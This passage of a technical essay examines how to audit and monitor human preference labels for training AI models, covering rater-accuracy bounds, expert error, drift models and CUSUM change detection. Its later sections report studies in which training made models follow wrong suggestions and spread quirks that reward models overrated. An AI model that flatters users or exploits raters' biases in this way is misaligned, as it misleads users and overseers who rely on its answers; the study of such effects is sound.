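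Raters who ignore correctness and follow tone could also produce the same pattern of agreement. Suppose the confident answer is on the left half the time and each rater independently picks it 90% of the time. The arithmetic is then the same as for raters who pick the correct answer 90% of the time. But if the confident answer is correct in 56% of the comparisons, these raters are right only about 55% of the time, like the raters in the invented project's bad category. The Dawid–Skene method would estimate their accuracy at 90% in both cases, because it treats what the raters agree on as the truth.

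Adding more raters does not help. The two explanations would still predict the same frequency for every possible pattern of labels, so no method that uses only the labels can distinguish between them. Recording each answer's tone would show that raters favour confident answers, but accurate raters would too if confident answers were nearly always correct.

The table does put bounds on the pair's average accuracy. On the 180 comparisons where the raters disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the other 820, they are both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore be between 9% and 91%. In general, if two raters disagree on a share $d$ of the comparisons, their average accuracy is between $d/2$ and $1 - d/2$, so frequent disagreement proves that there are errors.

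Numerical ratings have a similar problem. In the model that Liu, Steyvers and Ihler use, adding five to every worker's bias and subtracting five from every true value leaves all the answers unchanged, so the biases are "not identifiable solely from the crowdsourced labels". In their theory, the best design keeps one control item per worker to fix the level of the biases, even when the number of real questions grows without limit.

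More elaborate models include each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes proofs that the Dawid–Skene model is identifiable under certain conditions, but says it is unclear whether models with item difficulty are identifiable.

### Evidence from medical tests

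Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate several diagnostic tests for a disease without a definitive test for comparison. They use latent class models, in which the patient's true condition corresponds to the correct answer and the tests correspond to the raters. The standard version assumes that the tests make independent errors.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, studied what happens when this assumption is false. They simulated four tests, two of which tended to give the same result in patients with the disease, and fitted the standard model to 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings. The model typically overestimated the share of patients with the disease that those two tests detected. The median error was 9 percentage points, and in the most extreme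 cases it was about 40.

They also tried the usual checks of whether a model fits its data. The checks detected a problem in 65–74% of the datasets, but they identified the linked pair only 10–12% of the time. In 50–65% of the datasets, they indicated that the two unlinked tests were linked. A likely reason is that the model treats the linked pair's agreement as accuracy, and then cannot account for how often the other two tests agree. An auditor who used these checks to find raters with a shared bias might therefore flag the wrong ones.

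Adding the shared error to the model also gives it more unknowns than three raters' labels can determine. Three raters who each choose between two answers can produce eight patterns of labels. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so the data supply only seven independent numbers. The Dawid–Skene model already has seven unknowns, namely two error rates for each rater and the share of comparisons in which the left answer is correct, and the shared error adds an eighth. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) reports the same problem with diagnostic tests, where the data no longer gave a unique estimate.

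More tests provide enough data to estimate shared error, but the analyst still has to guess what form that error takes. In *Latent Class Analysis*, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) simulated five imperfect tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, under three models of how errors arise. Model fit was a poor guide to which model had generated the data. In one setting, 8% of 250 patients were infected and the tests shared errors because of unmeasured patient characteristics. The estimated detection rates in that setting were off by as much as 40 percentage points on average.

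Definitive results for 20% of the patients reduced the worst of these average errors to about 10 points. Koukounari and colleagues found that choosing the wrong model did much less harm than having no definitive results. A sparse audit covers far less than 20% of the data, but 20% of 250 patients is only 50 people. Each category in the invented project also gets 50 audits when experts check 1% of its labels.

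### Gaikwad's two worlds

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, offers a pair of theorems about learning from raters who are unreliable in one part of the work. The theorems use three quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the share of the work in which raters are unreliable.
- $\varepsilon$ is the strength of their bias there, meaning how far their choices lie from an even split.
- $\gamma$ is the loss if the assistant learns the wrong preferences for that part.

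Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, like one category out of 20, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Two possible worlds differ only in the unreliable part of the work, where answers of kind $A$ are better in the first world and answers of kind $B$ are better in the second. Only judgements from that part can therefore help a learner tell the worlds apart.

The lower bound says how badly any learner must do after $n$ judgements. At most a share $\alpha$ of them, on average, come from the unreliable part. Each of these carries a limited amount of information about which world is real, which Gaikwad calculates as

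$$\kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2$$

The learner's total information is therefore at most $n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)$. A standard inequality turns this into a minimum chance of picking the wrong world, and a wrong pick costs $\gamma$. The expected loss is then at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}$$

The upper bound gives the learner some help, in the form of an "oracle" that flags whether a context is unreliable. The learner draws contexts at random, keeps the flagged ones until it has $T$ of them, and decides by majority. The majority points to the wrong world with probability at most $e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. To reduce the loss from $\gamma$ to a target $\eta$, the learner needs

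$$T = \frac{\ln(\gamma/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

flagged judgements, and about $T/\alpha$ random draws to collect them. For a tenfold reduction, $T$ is 2.303 / 0.02, or about 115 judgements, and the learner must draw about 2,300 contexts.

Gaikwad concludes in the abstract that any algorithm without the flag needs "exponentially many samples", and that the flag overcomes this "exponential barrier". If this were right, a project that did not know where its raters were unreliable would have little chance of finding out.

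### What the two bounds establish

The objections below are new analysis, not taken from a published reply. They concern the paper's third version, dated 15 September 2025, which was the latest as of December 2025.

The exponential in the lower bound describes how quickly the minimum loss falls as the learner collects more samples, so the bound does not show that the learner needs exponentially many. The abstract gives the number of samples as $\exp(n\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, but in the proofs $n$ is itself the number of samples. The table applies both bounds to the example.

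| Reduction in loss | Draws that any learner needs, by the lower bound | Draws that are enough with a flag, by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 226 | 2,303 |
| 100 times | 794 | 4,605 |
| 1,000 times | 1,362 | 6,908 |

Each further tenfold reduction adds about 570 draws to one column and 2,300 to the other. Both bounds grow with the logarithm of the reduction and differ mainly by a constant factor. The lower bound is the smaller of the two, so it cannot prove that learning without the flag is harder than learning with it. Another form of the theorem shows that a small budget is not enough, which is true of almost any statistical question, and it applies only while $8\alpha Q\varepsilon^2$ stays below a fixed constant, where $Q$ is the number of judgements.

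A more serious problem concerns what the learner observes. In the third version, switching worlds reverses both the better answer and the direction of the raters' bias. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives the following.

| | Better answer | How often raters choose the better answer | How often raters choose $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | $A$ | 60% | 60% |
| Second world | $B$ | 40% | 60% |

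The raters choose $A$ 60% of the time in both worlds, so even a million labels flagged as unreliable would not show whether $A$ or $B$ is better. The proof of the upper bound assumes that each flagged observation has a different average in each world. Raw labels don't meet this assumption, but labels that an expert has marked right or wrong do, because 60% of them are right in the first world and 40% in the second. The majority test therefore needs audits. Gaikwad comes close to saying so in a later passage, proposing to estimate the bias from "held out adjudicated comparisons", meaning comparisons that somebody has settled.

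Gaikwad also describes the same setting differently, with raters choosing the worse answer 60% of the time in both worlds. They choose $A$ 40% of the time in the first world and 60% in the second, so raw labels can tell the worlds apart. But to reverse the raters' majority in the flagged part, the learner needs the information that they are wrong more often than right there. A flag that only marks them as "unreliable" does not provide it. In the invented project's bad category, where 55% of the labels are right, reversing them all would lower accuracy to 45%.

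The upper bound is sound if audits replace raw labels. With 115 audits in a known bad region, a project can tell whether raters there are mostly right or mostly wrong. The formula is cautious, since the majority of 115 audits would be misleading only about 1.4% of the time, and about 40 audits would keep the risk below 10%. Knowing where to look cuts expert time by a factor of $1/\alpha$, because the project can run the flag on 2,300 comparisons and send only 115 to an expert. Sampling a suspect category separately gives the same saving.

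An imperfect flag saves fewer audits. Suppose it catches 80% of the unreliable contexts and wrongly flags 5% of the reliable ones. By Gaikwad's formula for this case, only 46% of the flagged contexts are unreliable. The project must screen about 2,900 comparisons and audit about 250 of them to get 115 from unreliable contexts.

The auditor also needs a way to produce the flag. Gaikwad suggests training a program to predict where a preference model makes large errors on a set of audited comparisons, but this already requires audits. Gaikwad also suggests flagging contexts where two preference models disagree, but this would miss a bias that both learned from the same raters, because the models would agree.

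### When audits identify bias by context

An audit shows whether a rater's choice was right, which the label alone does not. Audits can identify how accuracy differs between contexts only if four conditions hold.

The project must choose audits at random within each context, because targeted audits alone leave the other labels unchecked. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a similar gap in medical studies that verify disease only in people who test positive on at least one of two tests. Statisticians can fill such a gap with an assumption, such as that the two tests are linked to the same degree in ill and healthy people, but they cannot confirm it from the unverified cases.

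The contexts must also be recorded, because audits of a category measure only its average accuracy. A category with 87% accuracy could be four-fifths ordinary questions at 95% and one-fifth drug-dose questions at 55%. If nobody has recorded which questions are about doses, more audits will only measure the 87% more precisely.

The experts' answers must be correct, or their errors must be of a kind that the project can measure and allow for.

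Finally, every context needs some audits, unless the project has a defensible rule for extrapolating from the audited ones. For example, a project might assume that accuracy in an unaudited category equals the average of the others. It can test this rule by leaving out each audited category in turn and predicting its accuracy from the rest. In the invented project, this would reveal an error of 32 points for the bad category. But if nobody audited the bad category, the test would cover only the other 19, which are all at 87%, and the rule would appear perfect. A project therefore needs a reason besides the test result to trust the rule, such as evidence that the raters, the type of question and the cues in the answers are the same as in the audited categories.

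When the conditions hold, audits identify how accurate the labels are in each context. If answer features are also recorded, audits can identify which features mislead raters in each context. They do not identify which of the unaudited labels are wrong. If experts audit 50 of the 5,000 labels in the bad category, they will find and correct about 22 mistakes, leaving about 2,230 mixed in with a larger number of correct labels.

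### Limits for contexts without audits

A project can still put limits on overall accuracy when some contexts have no audits. Suppose the audited categories cover 90% of the work and 86% of their labels are right. In the remaining 10%, every label could be wrong or every label could be right. Overall accuracy is therefore at least 0.9 × 86% = 77.4%, and at most 77.4% + 10% = 87.4%. In general, if audits cover a share $W$ of the work and find accuracy $\theta$,

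$$W\theta \;\le\; \text{overall accuracy} \;\le\; W\theta + (1 - W)$$

The distance between the limits is always the unaudited share. For the unaudited categories themselves, the limits are 0% and 100%.

Sampling error widens the range to about 75.5–89.3% if the 86% comes from 1,000 random audits. Ten thousand audits in the same categories would narrow it to about 76.8–88.0%, but no number of audits there could make it narrower than ten points. Moving 50 of the original 1,000 audits to the unaudited categories narrows it much more. If the experts find that 55% of the labels there are right, the estimate of overall accuracy is 82.9%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

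Second labels can tighten the limits a little without experts. If two raters disagree on 24% of the comparisons in the unaudited categories, their average accuracy there is between 12% and 88%, by the rule above. If the same range holds for the raters who supplied the original labels, overall accuracy is between 78.6% and 86.2%.

Assumptions can tighten the bounds much further. If raters in the unaudited categories do at least as well as a coin flip, overall accuracy is at least 82.4%. If they do no worse than in the weakest audited category, and accuracy there is 80%, overall accuracy is at least 85.4%. But a misleading cue can push raters below 50%, as it did with the confident medical answers in the opening example, and a bad context by definition does not resemble the rest, so accuracy there may be lower than in any audited category. Anyone who reports the narrower range should state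 the assumption beside it.

In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) build an assumption of this kind into the training. They assume that, on every comparison, the raters' chance of choosing an answer is within a fixed distance $\rho$ of the ideal chance, and train the model for the worst case within that limit. For any $\rho$, this amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty that grows as the model's preferences move away from those of its starting version.

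One test of the method used a small artificial problem in which a preference for style distorted the labels by up to 7.5 percentage points. The worst-case loss fell from 0.6960 to 0.6932, but the loss under ideal labels rose from 0.6923 to 0.6931. A loss of 0.6931, the natural logarithm of 2, is what a model gets by giving both answers a 50% chance. The average size of the model's departures from its starting version also fell from 0.4928 to 0.0025, so in this test the model avoided the raters' bias because it learned almost nothing from them.

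Li, Gaur and Aggarwal acknowledge that the true size of the error is unknown in practice and treat $\rho$ as a setting to tune. A single value for all comparisons suits context-dependent bias poorly, because a value that suits the 19 good categories is too small for the bad one, and raising it to cover the bad category discards good information from the rest. Audits by context could show where a larger value is needed.

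### When the experts make mistakes

Expert judgements also contain errors, and their effect depends on whether they resemble the raters' errors. Suppose the experts are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the raters. A rater then matches the expert when both are right or both are wrong. If the rater's true accuracy is $a$ and the expert's error rate is $e$, the share of matches is

$$m = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

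In the invented project, the raters' accuracy appears to be 79.6% instead of 87% in the good categories, and 54.0% instead of 55% in the bad one. This shrinks the gap between the categories from 32 points to about 26. The bad category is still easy to spot, but with only one category to test, detecting it takes about 18 audits instead of 10.

*Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* describes the same effect in medicine, where ignoring the errors of a reference test can make a new test look less accurate. One of its examples is malaria, where the reference test is an expert using a microscope, and the expert's accuracy is usually unknown.

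A project that knows the experts' error rate can reverse the calculation:

$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

To estimate $e$, the project can have two experts judge some of the same comparisons separately. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the comparisons. This estimate again relies on agreement, so it misses mistakes the experts share. Comparisons with planted errors are a better test, because the project knows the answers. It should run this test separately in each suspect context, since experts, like raters, may be reliable in some contexts and not in others.

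An expert who shares the raters' bias causes a much larger error. Suppose a confident tone leads every rater to the wrong answer on 45% of the comparisons in the bad category. If the same tone fools the expert on half of these comparisons, the raters appear to be right 77.5% of the time. If it fools the expert on 71% of them, the raters appear to be right 87% of the time, and the category looks exactly like the others. If it fools the expert every time, the raters appear to be perfectly accurate. More audits by the same expert do not help, and the correction for independent errors makes the estimate worse by raising a figure that is already too high.

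Committees of experts are a partial remedy. *As if sand were stone*, a study of how accurate medical gold standards are, estimates that about ten raters, each right 81% of the time, are needed to produce a 95% accurate answer key. It calls this estimate optimistic and warns against the common practice of relying on one to three raters. Ten experts per audit would use up most budgets, and even ten would not remove a bias they all share.

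Audits usually work better when the expert relies less on impressions. The expert can look up the dose, run the program or check the quotation, and record the source. If the suspected bias is towards confidence, somebody else can first reduce each answer to a plain list of claims, so that the expert doesn't see the tone. If the verdicts on the lists differ from those on the original answers, tone is probably influencing the expert too.

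Where no such check is possible, a project can treat the expert as one more fallible rater and estimate everyone's error rates together. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* supports this with medical simulations. Assuming that imperfect tests make independent errors gave much better estimates than treating one test as perfect, even when the errors were correlated. The estimates were still biased, so this approach reduces the effect of shared errors but does not eliminate it.

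### Comparisons that depend on values

Judgements of tone or values may have no correct answer. Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that their novel is bad, and 60% of raters prefer a gentle reply to a frank one. An expert who prefers the gentle reply will report that the raters are 60% accurate, an expert who prefers the frank one will report 40%, and further audits will not show which expert is right.

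An audit of such comparisons measures how far the labels depart from a standard that somebody chose, which can still be worth knowing. If the project's instructions put honesty before comfort, experts can judge which reply the instructions favour, and the audit can identify how often raters follow them in each context. The project should report this result as a rate of compliance. A low rate may mean that the raters misread the instructions, or that they understood them and disagreed.

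Audits cannot justify the standard they use to judge raters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats the question of how to elicit and combine the preferences of everyone an AI system affects as an alignment problem in its own right, and relates it to the basic theorems of welfare economics. A developer who picks an expert to settle value questions has already answered part of that question.

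When the aim is to reflect what users want, the right comparison is with users. If 60% of raters but only 45% of a random sample of users prefer the gentle reply, the raters lean 15 points further towards gentleness than the users do, even though none of their labels is wrong. With 400 users in the sample, the margin of error for the users' figure is about 5 points. The project can identify such a gap in any context where it can recruit a random sample of its intended users.

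## Detecting when labels become unreliable

An audit measures how accurate labels were when the raters made them, so a good result in January is weak evidence about labels made in June. Labels can get worse for three reasons. Raters may drift, coming to judge the same material differently. The project may change its rules or its workforce. Or the assistant may start giving answers that raters judge badly, even if the raters and rules stay the same. Each cause has a different remedy, so a project needs to find out why accuracy fell as well as when.

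### Telling the causes apart

A project needs both repeated gold items and fresh audits. Repeating old gold items keeps the material fixed, so a change in the pass rate must come from the raters or the rules. Fresh audits cover whatever the raters are labelling now, so changes in the material, the raters or the rules can all affect the results.

| Cause | Old gold items | Fresh audits | Further check |
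|---|---|---|---|
| Raters drift | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The same people do worse than before |
| New rules | Accuracy falls where the listed answers follow the old rules | Depends on how well raters apply the new rules | Settle the gold answers again under the new rules |
| New workforce | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Newcomers do worse, while long-serving raters do as well as before |
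| New kinds of answer from the assistant | No change | Accuracy falls | The same raters do worse on new comparisons than on old ones |

Raters who recognise old gold items will keep passing them, so the project should take these items from the test pool it never reveals and use them rarely. It should keep a few even after replacing most of its gold items to match the current assistant.

Suppose audits in one category show that raters got 87% of comparisons right in January and 77% in June. In June, the project also mixes some of January's comparisons into the ordinary work, and raters get 84% of them right. About three points of the ten-point drop then come from changes in the raters or the rules, and the other seven come from the new comparisons. If each figure is based on 400 labels, the margin of error for each difference is about five points, so only the seven-point part is well established.

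Timing is another clue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in the labels around new instructions, new model versions and changes in vendor policy. If many raters shift in the same week, a shared cause is more likely than dozens of independent changes. But a project that replaces its vendor, gold items and assistant in the same week will struggle to separate the effects. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, explains that exam boards comparing two tests with different examinees need some of the same raters and tasks in both. Uto cites a suggested minimum of five of each, but notes that nobody has justified the number.

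### Drift and ordinary inconsistency

Raters often contradict themselves without drifting. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would match their earlier choice at the same rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 68%), so disagreement indicates drift only if the changes lean in one direction.

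*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats to check whether annotators' labels drifted in one direction. Two annotators decided whether phrases in research papers were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on phrases from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. Only two of that annotator's 80 repeated items changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few changes to confirm a drift.

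Most existing preference data cannot support even this check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timing data the check requires. A project therefore has to plan its repeated items from the start.

Experts' standards can also drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea written by a person. They then tuned their system to these ratings and had the researchers rate a second selection of AI ideas, typically about three weeks later. The human idea was the same both times, but its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this rise, the apparent improvement in the AI ideas disappeared. The rise is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, and one repeated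 idea per person is little data on which to base a correction. The design is still worth copying by having experts occasionally judge some old audited comparisons again, without seeing their first verdicts, to check whether their standards have changed.

### A model of drifting severity

Exam researchers have adapted the many-facet Rasch model to follow each rater over time. The simplest version gives a rater a separate severity for each day and estimates the days independently. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links them. If $C_{jt}$ is the severity of rater $j$ on day $t$, then

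$$C_{jt} \sim N(C_{j,t-1},\ \sigma_j)$$

A rater's severity each day is the previous day's severity plus a random step. The typical step size, $\sigma_j$, is larger for raters whose severity changes more from day to day.

To test the model, Uto had ten ordinary raters score 134 student essays over four days, a quarter of them each day, in a different random order for each rater. Five more raters scored the same essays under instructions to behave abnormally. Three changed their severity from day to day, and two misused the five-point scale. The table gives the model's estimates for these five and for the ordinary rater who drifted most. Severity is on the same scale as the writers' ability, which has a standard deviation of about 1.

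| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | $\sigma_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to become harsher | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Told to become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Told to alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Told to use mainly scores 2, 3 and 4 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Told to use mainly scores 1, 3 and 5 | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
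| Ordinary rater with the most drift | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |

The model recovered all three patterns of changing severity, and correctly estimated little drift for the two raters who had only misused the scale. Eight of the ten ordinary raters were also steady, with $\sigma_j$ between 0.10 and 0.17. But the ordinary rater in the last row has a larger $\sigma_j$ than the rater who was told to become steadily more lenient. $\sigma_j$ does not distinguish a trend from fluctuation, so an analyst should also look at the daily estimates.

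Uto compared four versions of the model using WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data, where lower is better.

| Days linked | Raters may use the scale differently | WAIC, all 15 raters | WAIC, 10 ordinary raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4,662 | 3,134 |
| No | Yes | 4,687 | 3,152 |
| Yes | No | 4,924 | 3,257 |
| No | No | 4,952 | 3,279 |

Linking the days improved the fit every time, by 18 to 28 points. Letting raters use the scale differently improved it by 123 to 265 points. All four versions allow severity to change from day to day, so the comparison does not show whether a model without drift would have fit the ordinary raters just as well. Some workforces may not need a drift model, since Palermo found no collective drift among exam raters.

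Linking the estimates of rater severity across days helps most when data are scarce. In simulations where only two raters scored each essay, it cut the typical error in daily severity from 0.40 to 0.28. When every rater scored every essay, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.17. Uto generated the simulated scores from the linked model, so the comparison favours that model.

A preference project can use the same idea to track accuracy, or how much a confident tone sways raters, instead of severity. But linking periods can hide a sudden fall. Suppose accuracy in a category was 87% in about 100 earlier audits (1.9 logits, standard error 0.3), and the model assumes weekly changes of about 0.1 logits. In this week's 23 audits, accuracy was 77% (1.2 logits, standard error 0.5). The new audits get a weight of only 0.10/(0.10 + 0.25), or 29%, so the model's estimate is 85%. That estimate is reasonable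 if raters change slowly, but misleading if the project switched to a new assistant on Monday. The analyst should break the link between periods at any known change.

### How training changes the work

Training makes the assistant produce more of the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters misjudge one of those kinds, they will see more comparisons that they get wrong as training continues.

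Gaikwad describes the shift with exponential tilting, which multiplies the frequency of each item by $e^{\beta s}$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here $s$ is the item's score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, equal to one divided by the penalty for straying from the assistant's starting behaviour. Gaikwad applies the formula to contexts such as prompts. Training an assistant doesn't directly change what users ask, so it makes more sense to apply it to kinds of answer, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* does. If a kind of answer starts with a share $\rho_0$ and scores $d$ higher than the rest, its share becomes

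$$\rho = \frac{\rho_0\,e^{\beta d}}{\rho_0\,e^{\beta d} + 1 - \rho_0}$$

Suppose the bad category in the invented project is a kind of answer, such as confident advice on drug doses. These answers start at 5% of the work and score one unit higher than other answers. Raters judge them correctly 55% of the time, compared with 87% for everything else.

| Optimisation strength | Share of the misjudged kind | Overall accuracy |
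|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 70.6% |

Overall accuracy falls by 7.4 points between strengths 0 and 2, although no rater has changed. Gaikwad proves that the misjudged kind's share grows at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and membership in that kind. In this example the rate is $\rho(1-\rho)d$, which is about 5 points per unit of strength at the start and 20 points when the share reaches 28%. Early measurements can therefore underestimate how fast the problem will grow later.

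With the opening section's penalty of 0.1, $\beta$ is 10, and a lead of only 0.12 raises the share from 5% to about 15%.

The table's figures apply when the share of misjudged comparisons equals the share of misjudged answers. If raters instead struggle with a comparison whenever at least one of its two independently drawn answers is of the kind they misjudge, accuracy starts at 83.9% and falls faster, to 79.5% at strength 1 and 71.6% at strength 2.

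*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that strong optimisation can make a kind of answer more common despite its low average score, if a few answers of that kind score extremely high. Suppose ordinary answers score 0, while 90% of misjudged answers score −1 and 10% score 3. The misjudged answers average −0.6, and optimisation at strength 0.1 reduces their share from 5% to 4.8%. At strength 1, the few high scorers raise that share to 11% instead.

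In the main example, checking only accuracy within each kind of answer would miss the change. The project also needs to track how common each kind is, which takes no expert time if a program can classify the answers. If nobody has recorded the kind, the change will appear as falling accuracy in the project's existing categories.

### Measurements from real training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) measured this type of shift in a small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from another person. Training rewarded only correct answers, not agreement with the suggestion. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

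The models learned to follow suggestions only when doing so was correlated with correct answers during training. After 100 updates, those trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Those trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, were hardly influenced. The paper's example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.

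Soubki and colleagues also show that the change in the average level of any fixed trait of the answers equals a covariance:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ measures the trait in an answer, and $\omega$ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection. Its estimates, summed over training, ended within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion. The formula needs the probabilities from after each update, so it can explain past changes but not forecast new ones.

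OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example from a commercial assistant. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

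OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures also increased without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. Answers containing them had also entered the data for later training. A project that audits only the context where a reward applies could miss the same behavior in other contexts.

Neither investigation measured whether human raters became less accurate. The closest evidence is Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, though the training behind it is disputed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports that differences in reward changed the assistant's behaviour in every configuration it tested, but it does not track raters either. Li and colleagues warn that when raters label the assistant's newest answers, the assistant influences which comparisons they see, and training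 can amplify their errors in a feedback loop. No one has measured how quickly this loop lowers rater accuracy in practice.

### Why repeated significance tests mislead

Rerunning an ordinary significance test each week on all of a category's audits so far increases the risk of a false alarm. If the category's accuracy never changes, a 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the analyst looks once, and each further look raises the probability of at least one.

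| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Repeatedly testing the accumulated audits at a fixed significance level will eventually produce a false alarm. Testing each week's audits separately is worse because the weeks are independent, so ten weekly tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

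Combining all the audits also makes a real change harder to see, because the older audits outweigh the recent ones. After 1,500 audits at 87%, another 186 at 77% lower the running average only to 85.9%, which is within the margin of error of 1.6 points around 87%.

### The cumulative sum test

A better test adds up the evidence for a fall and discards old good news. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) describes Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, as one of the main tools for detecting changes. To use it, the project chooses an ordinary accuracy and a lower accuracy that it wants to detect, here 87% and 77%. Each audit then earns a score $z_n$, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 77% than at 87%:

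- A correct label scores $\ln(0.77/0.87) = -0.122$.
- A wrong label scores $\ln(0.23/0.13) = +0.571$.

The running sum starts at zero and follows the rule

$$S_n = \max(0,\ S_{n-1} + z_n)$$

The test signals a fall in accuracy when the sum $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. With $h = \ln 1000$, or 6.91, thirteen wrong labels in a row would trigger an alarm. If the first six audits are right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong and right, the sum goes 0, 0.57, 0.45, 1.02, 1.59, 1.47. The sum cannot drop below zero, so a thousand correct labels last year do not delay an alarm this year.

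While accuracy is 87%, the sum falls by an average of 0.032 per audit and stays near zero. At 77%, it rises by an average of 0.0372 per audit, so it takes about 186 audits (6.91/0.0372) to reach the threshold. At 55%, it rises by an average of 0.190 and takes about 36. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general form of the 77% calculation: the delay is roughly the threshold divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of results differs before and after the change.

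The number of weeks it takes to detect unreliable labels in a category depends on how many of its labels the project audits each week. For example, a project that audits 200 labels a week, spread evenly over 20 categories, audits ten per category.

| Audits per week in the category | Delay for a fall to 77% | Delay for a fall to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 19 weeks | 4 weeks |
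| 50 | 4 weeks | Under a week |

If the hypothetical project has only 1,000 audits in total, each category gets about 50. That is usually enough for the test to detect a drop to 55%, but the project would probably end before the test detected a drop to 77%.

Gold items can speed up detection when raters or rules are the cause. If each of the 50 raters answers one old gold item in the category every week, a second CUSUM gets 50 results a week without new expert time. The answers should cover many different items, because the test assumes independent results.

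### The cost in false alarms

A lower threshold gives faster warnings but more false ones. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ audits for a threshold of $h$, or 1,000 audits when $h = \ln 1000$. This bound is very cautious for this test, since a rough calculation puts the true average at about 40,000 audits.

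| Threshold | Audits to signal a fall to 77% | Audits to signal a fall to 55% | Audits per false alarm, guaranteed | Audits per false alarm, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 124 | 24 | At least 100 | 4,000 |
| ln 1000 | 186 | 36 | At least 1,000 | 40,000 |

At 200 audits a week across all 20 categories, the estimates imply a false alarm about every 20 weeks with the lower threshold and every four years with the higher one. The lower threshold would detect a fall to 77% about six weeks sooner. It is probably the better choice if following up an alarm takes a day, but not if every alarm stops production.

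*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* explains that the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the risk of a false alarm over any period can be calculated from the average wait alone. In a year of 10,400 audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% with the higher threshold and 93% with the lower.

No test detects a change fastest for every date on which it might occur. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, says he therefore proposed judging tests by their worst-case average delay for a given average time to a false alarm. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay. Replacing CUSUM with another test would therefore not make up for too few audits, at least by this standard.

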